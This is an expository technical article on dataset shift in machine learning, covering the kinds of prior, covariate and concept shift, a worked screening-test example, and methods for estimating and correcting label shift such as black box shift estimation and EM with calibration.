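# Environmental datashift and the mathematics used to model it

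## What is environmental datashift, and why does it make a trained model fail?

Environmental datashift is a failure of machine-learning systems that occurs when the world changes between a model's training and its use. The model still applies the patterns it learned from the old data, but some of them no longer hold. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) opens with a spam filter that took years to build and then faces kinds of spam that did not exist when the work began. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes how forecasts of electricity demand based on past usage, temperature and humidity go wrong in the same way once the climate changes and renewable energy spreads.

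Most research on the problem uses the terms "dataset shift" and "distribution shift". Researchers treat the environment before and after the change as two probability distributions, and ask which parts of the first stay the same in the second.

### Expected loss and the assumption behind it

Consider a model $f$ that predicts a label $Y$ from an input $X$, for instance the presence of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. The training distribution $P$ is the joint distribution of input and label that produced the training examples. The deployment distribution $Q$ is the joint distribution that produces the cases the model handles in use. (Many papers call them source and target.) A loss function $\ell$ puts a price on each prediction, most simply 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The expected loss of $f$, also known as its risk, is the average price over the whole distribution:

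$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

With the 0–1 loss this is just the probability of an error.

Nobody knows $P$, so training algorithms minimise the average loss over the $n$ examples at hand, $\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$. This substitution relies on the assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, define both conditions for data that arrive over time. Identical distribution means that the joint distribution of an input and its label is the same at every moment. Independence means that earlier labels carry no information about the current one. If both hold, the average loss of any fixed rule approaches its expected loss as $n$ grows. If the set of candidate rules is also not too rich for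 the amount of data, the rule with the lowest average loss has an expected loss close to the lowest in the set.

All of this concerns $P$. A developer who wants a guarantee about deployment has to add the equation $Q = P$, which textbook methods take for granted, as Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues point out. When the equation is false, the two expected losses differ by

$$R_Q(f) - R_P(f) = \sum_{x,y}\big[Q(x,y) - P(x,y)\big]\,\ell(f(x),y),$$

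with an integral in place of the sum for continuous inputs. For a given model, the number of training examples appears nowhere on the right-hand side. A larger sample from $P$ gives a better estimate of $R_P$ and no information about the gap. A held-out test set does not expose the gap either, because developers ordinarily split it off from the same data, and its score is then one more estimate of $R_P$. *Tutorial* (2019), an overview of safe and reliable machine learning, gives the case of a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. It did well on data from the hospital where its developers had trained it and significantly worse at two other hospital networks.

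The same formula shows that a shift can be harmless, because a difference between $Q$ and $P$ raises the expected loss only if it moves probability towards cases where the model's loss is higher. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, argues that for safety in general, a difference in distribution does not by itself establish a failure, and no general rule relates the size of an unspecified distance between distributions to the size of the risk.

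### Two factorisations and four kinds of shift

If $Q$ could differ from $P$ in any way at all, training data would be worthless as evidence about deployment. Every model of datashift therefore assumes that some part of $P$ survives. The candidates come from the two ways of writing a joint distribution as a product:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

In the first product, $P(X)$ is the distribution of inputs and $P(Y\mid X)$ is the posterior, the probability of each class given the input. In the second, $P(Y)$ is the class prior, the share of each class in the population (in medicine, the prevalence), and $P(X\mid Y)$ is the class-conditional distribution, the distribution of inputs within each class.

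Both products are correct for any data. The choice between them matters when somebody claims that one factor has changed and the other has not, because assuming a fixed $P(Y\mid X)$ is different from assuming a fixed $P(X\mid Y)$. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) bases the choice on the direction of causation. It uses the first product where the inputs cause the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and the second where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.

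| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior shift (also label shift, target shift) | $P(Y)$ | $P(X\mid Y)$ | A disease becomes rarer, and its symptoms stay the same |
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y\mid X)$ | A smoking ban changes people's habits, and the cancer risk that goes with each habit stays the same |
| Concept shift | $P(Y\mid X)$ | $P(X)$, in the pure case | Patients report the same symptoms as before, which now more often mean a different disease |
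| Class-conditional shift | $P(X\mid Y)$ | $P(Y)$, in the pure case | Spam is as common as before and uses new wording |

The first three rows match current usage. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) gives the same definitions and describes label shift as the same phenomena at different base rates. Usage is looser for the last two rows. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call both concept shift, and which one they mean depends on the causal direction of the problem.

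The rows are not mutually exclusive. By Bayes' rule, the posterior depends on the class prior, so a prior shift generally changes $P(Y\mid X)$ as well. Souza and colleagues explain that this matters because a classifier in effect labels each region of the input space with the most common class there. Where the classes overlap, a change in their shares can change which one is most common, even though the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

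Another example from Souza and colleagues raises every value of a feature by two units, for both classes, and leaves the class proportions unchanged. Only $P(X\mid Y)$ changes in the factorisation $P(X\mid Y)P(Y)$, but both factors change in $P(Y\mid X)P(X)$. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside shifts that change both factors because they considered them rarer than the others and impossible to solve. Souza and colleagues see no reason to think such shifts are rare, and their example supports them, since a sensor whose readings drift upwards could produce one. The example also suggests that a shift that looks impossible to solve in one factorisation can look fairly simple in the other.

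### A screening test in a new population

For example, a medical screening test might correctly identify 90% of sick people and 80% of healthy people. Its developers trained it on a population in which half the people were sick, but doctors now use it in a population in which 5% are. This is a pure prior shift because the share of sick people changes while $P(X\mid Y)$, the distribution of test inputs among sick people and among healthy people, stays the same.

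| Per 1,000 people | Training population | Deployment population |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 500 | 50 |
| Sick people with an alarm | 450 | 45 |
| Healthy people with an alarm | 100 | 190 |
| Sick people missed | 50 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 81.8% | 19.1% |
| Share of all results that are wrong | 15% | 19.5% |

If $\pi$ stands for the share of the population that is sick, Bayes' rule gives the share of correct alarms directly:

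$$P(\text{sick}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.2\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The probability that a person who tests positive is sick falls from about 82% to about 19%, though the test has not changed. Healthy people now outnumber the sick by 19 to 1, so a false-alarm rate of 20% produces about four false alarms for every true one. A doctor who learned from the training data that most alarms mean disease, and still diagnoses on that basis, will now be wrong about roughly 80% of the people who test positive.

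The error rate is a much weaker warning sign. It rises by only 4.5 percentage points, which is the change in the class prior (45 points) multiplied by the difference between the test's error rates on the healthy and on the sick (20% minus 10%). If the test had equal error rates on the two groups, its overall error rate would not change, even though a much smaller share of its alarms would be correct. If the test instead caught 80% of the sick and cleared 90% of the healthy, the overall error rate would fall from 15% to 10.5%. Anyone who monitored only the error rate would see an improvement, while the share of correct alarms dropped from 89% to 30%.

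The original test is also no longer the best available rule. Following its result gives the fewest errors in the training population, but in the deployment population it errs on 19.5% of people, while ignoring the test and calling everybody healthy errs on 5%. Expected loss can rise without this second harm, if the task becomes harder for every possible rule and the old model does worse than before but is still the best available.

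Whether doctors should ignore the alarms depends on the loss function. For every 1,000 people tested, the alarms correctly flag 45 sick people and wrongly flag 190 healthy ones. If missing a case is more than about 4.2 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarms are still worth acting on. Either way, an alarm no longer means an 82% chance of disease, but a developer who knows the new class prior can correct that figure without retraining.

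A training population can be half sick in practice. Amos Storkey, in the first chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, describes how developers who want to predict rare events discard data from the common class until the classes are equal in size, because a sample with the natural class shares would have to be unmanageably large to contain enough rare cases. This balancing creates a prior shift of known size between $P$ and $Q$. If the developers instead collect their data during an epidemic that then passes, the shift is environmental. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but developers who balanced the data can look up the original class shares, while those who sampled during an epidemic have to estimate the new ones.

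Real populations rarely differ in the class prior alone. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia. Its training data came from hospitalised patients, but it was meant for triage, deciding whether to admit a patient. People at triage have not yet been admitted, so they may differ from the training patients in how ill they are and in the care that affected their recorded outcomes.

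### What makes a shift environmental

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) defines the environment of a machine-learning system as the real world that generates its data. Trends, seasons and outside shocks such as a service outage change that world. These changes happen before anyone measures anything, so they pass through the whole system and can look like a fault inside it.

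Some of the changes are physical. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions rain or fog heavier than the designers anticipated, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain. Other changes are social. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (2024), a guide for project teams, lists new laws and policies, changes in how institutions record data, and shifts in the culture or behaviour of the people the data describe. Health care data can differ between places as well as over time, and Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) built the software described in *dashi* to examine both.

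Environmental datashift covers only the changes that would have happened without the model. A deployed model can also change its own data, as a recommendation system does when its suggestions alter what users like, and this kind of shift needs different mathematics. Maier, Maier and David (2025) observe in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that classical machine learning leaves out this influence and treats the objective as static. The boundary is not always clear. Spam may change because different products are on sale, which is environmental, or because senders reword it to get past a particular filter, which is a response to the model. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* classifies such deliberate attacks separately, as adversarial shift.

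### The name and its rivals

"Datashift" is a variant of "dataset shift". Moreno-Torres and colleagues credit the 2009 book with the first use of "dataset shift", for cases in which the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and test. Researchers had also called the same problem concept drift, changes of classification, changing environments, contrast mining, fracture points and fractures between data, so anyone who searched for one name would miss the work under the others. Moreno-Torres and colleagues recommended "dataset shift" for any difference between the two joint distributions. Researchers have only partly followed this advice. Those who work on data streams still commonly call any change "concept drift", and *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) uses "data shift".

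"Environmental datashift" is not a standard term. Here it has the literal meaning of its two words, a difference between $P$ and $Q$ caused by the world outside the model. The closest terms to "environmental" are "shifts in environment" and "environmental change". The pneumonia-triage paper and *Tutorial* both use "shifts in environment" for a mismatch between the place where a model is trained and the place where it is used. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) formally defines "environmental change" more narrowly than its everyday sense, as a change in which some input features keep their relation to the label while others lose it. For example, a watery background may lose its relation to the label after a classifier has used it to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

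The names of the individual kinds of shift need more caution, especially "label shift" and "concept shift", because papers use them differently. Suppose that a classifier trained on cats and dogs receives a picture of a fox. Hodge and colleagues use a new class like this to illustrate label shift, although their formal definition is the usual one, also called prior shift, in which $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X\mid Y)$ stays fixed. The fox does not fit this definition well, because the training data contained no foxes and so gave no distribution of fox pictures that could stay fixed. Tamang and colleagues classify the fox as concept shift, or semantic shift. A new class violates overlap, the condition that everything possible in deployment had a positive probability in training, and methods built for prior shift have no training examples of the new class to use.

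Moreno-Torres and colleagues set out to standardise the terms, but their paper defines prior shift in two different ways. The body of the article defines it by a fixed $P(X\mid Y)$, while the closing summary mistakenly uses a fixed $P(Y\mid X)$. The second version describes a form of covariate shift, because if the posterior stays the same and the class shares change, the distribution of inputs must have changed too. It is therefore safer to identify a type of shift by its symbols than by its name.

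### Datashift in lists of AI failure modes

Writers on AI safety have counted the problem among the basic ways a system can fail since at least 2016, when Dario Amodei and colleagues included a section on "Robustness to Distributional Change" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They worried about systems that are both wrong and confident. Some of them had seen in their own work that a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy ones, yet often assigns high confidence to its wrong answers. Their other example is an imagined cleaning robot that has found harsh cleaning materials useful on factory floors and could do a lot of harm by using them in an office.

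*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists failures for engineers, lawyers and policymakers, and separates those caused by an attacker from unintended ones. "Distributional shifts" is one of six unintended failures. In the example given, two game-playing agents had learned to reach a goal without touching lava, but they no longer avoided the lava after experimenters moved it slightly. The list has separate entries for noisy or tilted images and for systems that nobody tested under realistic conditions. In the notation above, noisy and tilted images are also cases of $Q \neq P$, and unrealistic testing is one reason developers fail to notice such cases. The list sorts failures by what an engineer would see, which helps with diagnosis but gives a statistician little information about which factor has changed.

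A more recent list partly closes that gap. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt failure mode and effects analysis, a method from reliability engineering that pairs each way of failing with its causes, warning signs and remedies. "Distribution/concept drift" is the first entry in their table. They name new users, sensors, policies and document collections as typical causes, and they recommend monitoring for drift, re-evaluating the model on the affected cases and routing doubtful cases conservatively. One of their warning signs is a change in the model's internal representations of its inputs, which would fit a covariate shift and could also accompany a prior shift. Another is performance that decays while the inputs remain stable, which points to a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ that monitoring only the inputs would miss.

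## How is a change in class priors modelled and corrected?

Prior shift is comparatively easy to correct, because everything unknown about deployment fits into a short list of numbers, one share for each class. Since $P(X\mid Y)$ stays fixed, the deployment distribution is

$$Q(x,y) = Q(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

*Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) argues that this makes prior shift more tractable than covariate shift, since labels usually have far fewer dimensions than inputs. The developer still has to estimate the new class prior without labelled deployment data and correct the model's posteriors for it.

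### Correcting the posterior when the new prior is known

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction by writing Bayes' rule once for each distribution:

$$P(x\mid y)=\frac{P(y\mid x)\,P(x)}{P(y)},\qquad Q(x\mid y)=\frac{Q(y\mid x)\,Q(x)}{Q(y)}.$$

Under prior shift the two left-hand sides are equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving for the new posterior gives

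$$Q(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\cdot\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\,P(y\mid x).$$

The factor $P(x)/Q(x)$ is the same for every class, so it disappears once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one:

$$Q(y\mid x)=\frac{w(y)\,P(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'} w(y')\,P(y'\mid x)},\qquad w(y)=\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

The ratio $w(y)$ is the importance weight of class $y$. The new posterior is the old one multiplied by this weight and rescaled, which requires neither retraining the model nor estimating $P(X\mid Y)$.

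Suppose that a model trained at 50% prevalence gives a patient a score of 0.80 for disease, and that the prevalence in deployment is 5%. The weight is $0.05/0.50=0.1$ for the sick and $0.95/0.50=1.9$ for the healthy, so the corrected probability is

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.80}{0.1\times 0.80+1.9\times 0.20}=\frac{0.08}{0.46}\approx 0.17.$$

The correction multiplies the odds of disease by a single factor. A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of disease. The population used to have one healthy person for every sick one and now has nineteen, so the odds are divided by 19 and fall to 4 to 19. By the same arithmetic, a patient now needs an original score of 0.95 to have an even chance of being sick. With two classes, the correction keeps patients in the same order from most to least likely to be sick, so it affects decisions only by moving the threshold. With three or more classes, it can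 also change the order.

Sometimes the new prior is available from another source. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) gives the example of a hypothetical classifier of disease subtypes that is moved to a second country, where the health service has counted past cases of each subtype but never measured the diagnostic markers. These counts are enough for the correction, though not for training a new model.

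The correction can still help when the counts are approximate, but errors in them carry over to the adjusted scores. If the developer in the example above assumed a prevalence of 10%, the score of 0.80 would become 0.31 instead of 0.17. In experiments with approximate class distributions, Heiser and colleagues found that adjustment often still reduced the loss, depending on the size of the shift and the precision of the estimate. They also studied adjustments that do not assume prior shift. One chooses the class weights so that the adjusted predictions, averaged over the deployment data, match the known class distribution. If that distribution is exact, this adjustment is guaranteed not to increase the logarithmic loss under any kind of shift. A lower loss does not imply a correct posterior, however, and the Bayes correction gives the correct posterior only when $P(X\mid Y)$ has stayed fixed.

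A developer who knows nothing about the new prior could instead use the decision rule that is optimal for the least favourable prior. Saerens and colleagues mention this min-max approach as a way to avoid estimating the new prior, but for most tasks the unlabelled deployment data contain enough information to do better.

### Estimating the new prior from the alarm rate

Researchers study the estimation of class shares in unlabelled data under names such as quantification and prevalence estimation. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, explains that the problem has no unique answer in general, because many joint distributions of inputs and labels produce the same distribution of inputs. The assumption of prior shift rules out enough of these joint distributions for a simple calculation to estimate the class shares.

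Let $\pi$ be the unknown share of sick people. A screening test with a true-positive rate TPR and a false-positive rate FPR raises alarms at the rate

$$a=\text{TPR}\cdot\pi+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \pi=\frac{a-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

The test from the earlier example, with rates of 90% and 20%, raises an alarm for 23.5% of people in deployment. Using this alarm rate as the prevalence would give an estimate almost five times too high. The formula gives $(0.235-0.20)/(0.90-0.20)=0.05$, which is the true prevalence of 5%.

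Machine-learning researchers call this estimate the adjusted count, and epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen correction. Tasche traces research on the problem back at least to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck.

The uncorrected count can also be too low. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients had the disease and the detector flagged about 0.1% of them. In January it flags 5%. They suspect that the true prevalence is higher, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to miss doubtful cases. If the detector catches half of all cases, its false-positive rate must be about 0.05% to produce the August figures, and the formula then gives a January prevalence of almost 10%.

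The calculation can use error rates measured on the training distribution because prior shift leaves those rates unchanged. A classifier's output depends on the label only through the input, so if the inputs within each class have the same distribution as before, the outputs do too. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, calls prior shift robust because it is still prior shift after a classifier reduces the input to a single yes or no. Covariate shift is generally not preserved by this reduction, so the same calculation fails there.

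### Black box shift estimation

The adjusted count extends to any number of classes $k$. Saerens and colleagues already described the general form in 2002 as the standard procedure, under the name of the confusion matrix method. Lipton and colleagues later supplied guarantees for it and tested it on images. Their version, black box shift estimation, treats the classifier $f$ as a black box and uses only its predictions. The confusion matrix $C$ records how often each combination of predicted and true class occurs in training, $C_{ij}=P(f(X)=i,\,Y=j)$. The vector $\mu$ records how often the classifier predicts each class in deployment, $\mu_i=Q(f(X)=i)$. Because the error rates within each class are unchanged,

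$$\mu_i=\sum_j P(f(X)=i\mid Y=j)\,Q(Y=j)=\sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mu=Cw.$$

This is a system of $k$ linear equations in the $k$ unknown importance weights. For the screening test it reads

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.45&0.10\\0.05&0.40\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_{\text{sick}}\\w_{\text{healthy}}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.235\\0.765\end{pmatrix}.$$

The solution is $w_{\text{sick}}=0.1$ and $w_{\text{healthy}}=1.9$, the same weights that turned a score of 0.80 into 0.17. In practice the procedure has five steps:

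1. Split the labelled training data in two and train the classifier on one half.
2. Run the classifier on the other half and record its confusion matrix.
3. Run it on the unlabelled deployment inputs and record the share of each predicted class.
4. Solve the linear system for the weights, and multiply each weight by the old class share to get the new share.
5. Use the weights to correct the posteriors, or retrain the model with the loss on each training example multiplied by the weight of its class.

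Sampling error can make the estimated weight of a rare class negative. Lipton and colleagues set such weights to zero, because a negative weight would make mistakes on that class lower the loss during retraining.

They prove that the estimates converge to the true weights as both samples grow, on three conditions:

- $P(X\mid Y)$ is the same in training and deployment.
- Every class that occurs in deployment also occurred in training. A class may disappear, in which case its weight is zero, but a new class has no column in the confusion matrix.
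- The confusion matrix is invertible, so that only one set of weights fits the equations.

The classifier does not have to be accurate. With two classes, the matrix is invertible whenever the true-positive and false-positive rates differ, so even a test that raised alarms for 20% of the sick and 90% of the healthy would work. A developer can check invertibility on the training data, but the other two conditions concern the deployment distribution, and a violation can go unnoticed. For example, if the disease became milder and the test caught only 70% of cases, the alarm rate would be 22.5% and the estimated prevalence would be 3.6% instead of 5%.

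### Nearly singular confusion matrices

A matrix that is only just invertible satisfies the third condition but can still give useless estimates. With two classes, the formula divides any error in the alarm rate by TPR − FPR, which is close to zero for such a matrix. The table below shows the effect for tests of different quality when 1,000 people take each test, the true prevalence is 5%, and the developer knows the error rates exactly.

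| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Expected alarm rate | Standard error of the estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 23.5% | 1.9 percentage points |
| 60% | 20% | 22.0% | 3.3 percentage points |
| 30% | 20% | 20.5% | 12.8 percentage points |
| 20% | 20% | 20.0% | No estimate possible |

Even the good test leaves a wide margin of error around 5%, and the test in the third row could not distinguish a prevalence of 5% from 20%. In practice the error rates are also estimates, which adds to the uncertainty.

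For the general case, Lipton and colleagues measure closeness to singularity by the smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$ of the confusion matrix, which is zero when the matrix is not invertible. With $n$ labelled examples, $m$ deployment inputs and a constant $c$, they prove that with high probability

$$\|\hat w-w\|^2\le\frac{c}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right).$$

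Both terms in the brackets shrink with more data, and the first grows with the size of the shift. The factor in front depends on the classifier, and with training classes of equal size it is about 60 times as large for the test in the third row of the table as for the test in the first. The bound also requires $n>80\log(n)/\sigma_{\min}^2$, which is roughly 5,800 labelled examples for the first test and more than 500,000 for the third. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and the estimator may do well with far fewer examples.

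A rare class makes the correction less reliable even when the classifier is perfect, because $\sigma_{\min}$ then equals the share of the rarest class in training. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise that developers who can choose what to label should collect equal numbers from each class and correct the prior afterwards. A classifier may also never predict a rare class, which leaves a row of zeros in the matrix and makes it impossible to invert. Replacing the predicted class with the predicted probabilities often fixes this. If it doesn't, the developer can merge the classes that the model cannot tell apart and estimate their combined share.

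Azizzadenesheli and colleagues address the same weakness with regularisation. They point out that with few samples the estimated matrix can happen to lie arbitrarily close to a singular one, and its inverse can then be arbitrarily bad. They estimate the amount of shift, $\theta=w-1$, which is zero for every class if nothing has changed. With $b=\mu-C\mathbf{1}$, the difference between the predicted class shares in deployment and in training, the linear system becomes $C\theta=b$. They solve

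$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\ \|\hat C\theta-\hat b\|_2+\Delta\,\|\theta\|_2,$$

where $\Delta$ is a bound on the error in the estimated confusion matrix. The penalty pulls the answer towards "no shift", and more strongly when the matrix is uncertain. The resulting error bound still contains $1/\sigma_{\min}$, but it needs no minimum sample size. The theory sets $\Delta$ too high for practical use, and in their experiments one hundredth of the theoretical value worked better.

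The estimate then goes through a second reduction, $\hat w=1+\lambda\hat\theta$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. For a classifier retrained with these weights, the bound on the excess loss in deployment contains the terms

$$(1-\lambda)\,\|\theta\|_2+\lambda\,\epsilon_\theta,$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ bounds the error in $\hat\theta$. At $\lambda=0$ the developer ignores the shift and pays for all of it, and at $\lambda=1$ the developer trusts the estimate and pays for its errors. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues tested the trade-off on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training examples in which five of the ten digits were rare. With fewer than about ten deployment inputs, unweighted training gave the most accurate classifier. Between 10 and 500 an intermediate $\lambda$ was best, and above 1,000 the full weights were.

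They also compared their method with black box shift estimation on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their method did better in all settings, with the clearest gains for large shifts and small samples. They caution that in some cases a model trained without any weights beat both methods, which matters more to a developer than how the two ranked. They draw no general conclusion about real data, which usually violate the prior shift assumption.

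### The expectation-maximisation method

Counting predicted classes throws information away, because a patient with a score of 0.51 counts for as much as one with 0.99. The method of Saerens and colleagues uses the scores themselves. It looks for the class prior that makes the observed deployment inputs most probable. Under prior shift, the probability of an input is

$$Q(x)=\sum_y P(x\mid y)\,Q(y)=P(x)\sum_y \frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y)}\,Q(y).$$

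$P(x)$ does not depend on the unknown prior, so the task is to choose $Q(Y)$ to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sum_y\frac{P(y\mid x_i)}{P(y)}\,Q(y).$$

Everything here except $Q(y)$ comes from the trained model. Saerens and colleagues find the maximum with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general algorithm for problems with hidden data, which here are the deployment labels. It starts with the training prior as its guess and then alternates between two steps:

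1. Correct the posterior of every deployment input by the Bayes formula, as if the current guess were the true prior.
2. Average the corrected posteriors over all deployment inputs, and take the result as the next guess.

In the screening example, the probability of disease in the training population is 81.8% after an alarm and 11.1% without one. In deployment, 23.5% of people have an alarm, so the first round of EM gives an average of $0.235\times0.818+0.765\times0.111$, or 27.7%. This is closer to the truth than the starting value of 50%, but it is still too high because the posteriors are too high. The next rounds give 18.4%, 13.9% and 11.4%, and the estimates converge to 5%. For a test with only two results, EM gives the same answer as the adjusted count, but the two methods give different answers when the model outputs graded scores.

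Saerens and colleagues warned that the algorithm might stop at a local maximum. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the objective is concave, so any local maximum is also global.

The original experiments used small neural networks trained on classes of equal size. On an artificial problem with two classes, ten networks were each trained on 1,000 cases and then tested on sets with priors from 10% to 90%. At a true prior of 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion matrix method 18.1%. Correcting with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true prior would have given. The table shows results on three medical data sets, where the networks were trained on 50 cases of each class and the true prior in the test set was 20%.

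| Data set | Prior estimated by EM | Prior estimated from the confusion matrix | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with the true prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

EM gave the better estimate in two of the three cases. The choice of method affected accuracy less. Confusion-matrix correction came within two percentage points of EM on diabetes and within half a point on the other two.

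When the prior had not changed, correction lowered accuracy on the artificial problem from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend first using a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the prior has changed. If it has not, twice the logarithm of the ratio of the likelihood after adjustment to the likelihood before it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. On the artificial problem, the test detected every change and raised no false alarms.

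### Why the likelihood method needs calibrated posteriors

EM requires a fixed $P(X\mid Y)$ and no new classes. It also requires the model to be calibrated, because it uses the model's scores as probabilities. A model is calibrated on the training distribution if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that 80% of patients with a score of 0.80 are sick. With several classes, the match must hold for the whole vector of scores, which is called canonical calibration. Calibrated scores need not equal the true posteriors $P(Y\mid X)$, so a crude model can be calibrated. Modern neural networks are often badly miscalibrated even when they are accurate.

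Suppose a classifier trained on equal classes is right about 84% of the sick and 84% of the healthy but always reports 95% confidence. If the prevalence in deployment is 5%, it flags $0.84\times0.05+0.16\times0.95=19.4\%$ of people. EM treats the reported confidence as the real accuracy and solves $0.95\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)=0.194$, which gives a prevalence of 16% instead of 5%. If the classifier reported only 70% confidence, EM would expect it to flag 30% of people even if nobody were sick. This is more than the 19.4% observed, so the estimate would be zero. More deployment data would not correct either estimate.

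Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, analyse a classifier of this type and show that the error is proportional both to the size of the shift and to the miscalibration. They also prove the first general guarantee for the likelihood method. If the model is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from predicted probabilities, is invertible, the estimated weights converge to the true ones. Invertibility is thus a condition for both families of methods. When calibration is imperfect, the error satisfies

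$$\|\hat w-w\|\le\frac{1}{\sigma_f}\Big(O_p(m^{-1/2})+c\,\mathcal{E}(f)\Big).$$

The first term in the brackets is sampling error, which falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of deployment inputs. The second is the calibration error $\mathcal{E}(f)$ multiplied by a constant, which does not depend on $m$. The factor $\sigma_f$ has the same role as $\sigma_{\min}$ in black box shift estimation. It is small when the model's scores barely separate the classes.

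After training a model, developers can repair its calibration using labelled data held out from the training set. The most popular method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs (logits) by one number before converting them into probabilities. This can make the model less confident overall, but Alexandari and colleagues found that it often leaves the average prediction for a class above or below that class's true share. They proposed bias-corrected temperature scaling, which also adds an adjustable constant for each class.

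The old prior $P(y)$ in the denominator also needs to be chosen carefully. It can be estimated by counting labels in the training data or by averaging the model's predictions on that data. Alexandari and colleagues prove that if there is no shift, EM returns the original prior only when $P(y)$ is the average prediction. The two estimates agree if the predictions are unbiased, but can differ greatly if they are not. In a test with photographs of the retina, they applied ordinary temperature scaling and then EM. Accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points when $P(y)$ came from averaged predictions, but fell by 65 points in one setting and 92 in another when it came from the labels.

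Calibration also matters when developers estimate the weights by black box shift estimation. The method can estimate the weights correctly even if the model is miscalibrated, but the Bayes correction then multiplies them by the model's scores. Alexandari and colleagues note that multiplying by miscalibrated scores can reduce accuracy. Retraining with weighted examples avoids this problem in principle, though they cite earlier findings that importance weights work less well than expected in deep networks.

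### How the estimators compare

Alexandari and colleagues compared EM with black box shift estimation and the regularised estimator on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred classes) and the retina photographs, which are graded for diabetic damage. They created the shifts by resampling the test data. For the CIFAR sets, they drew the new class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls the severity of the shift. At $\alpha = 0.1$ a few classes dominate, and at $\alpha = 10$ the classes stay fairly equal. For the retina photographs, they changed the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50% or 90%. They ran 100 trials for each setting. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated weights before and after bias-corrected temperature scaling. Black box shift estimation and the regularised estimator are both shown in the version that uses predicted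 probabilities.

| Setting | Calibrated? | EM | Black box shift estimation | Regularised estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.1$, 8,000 examples | No | 0.0080 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| | Yes | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| CIFAR-100, $\alpha=0.1$, 10,000 examples | No | 1.716 | 0.443 | 0.288 |
| | Yes | 0.116 | 0.304 | 0.236 |
| CIFAR-100, $\alpha=10$, 10,000 examples | No | 0.363 | 0.140 | 0.101 |
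| | Yes | 0.088 | 0.097 | 0.073 |
| Retina, 90% healthy, 1,500 examples | No | 0.057 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| | Yes | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.022 |

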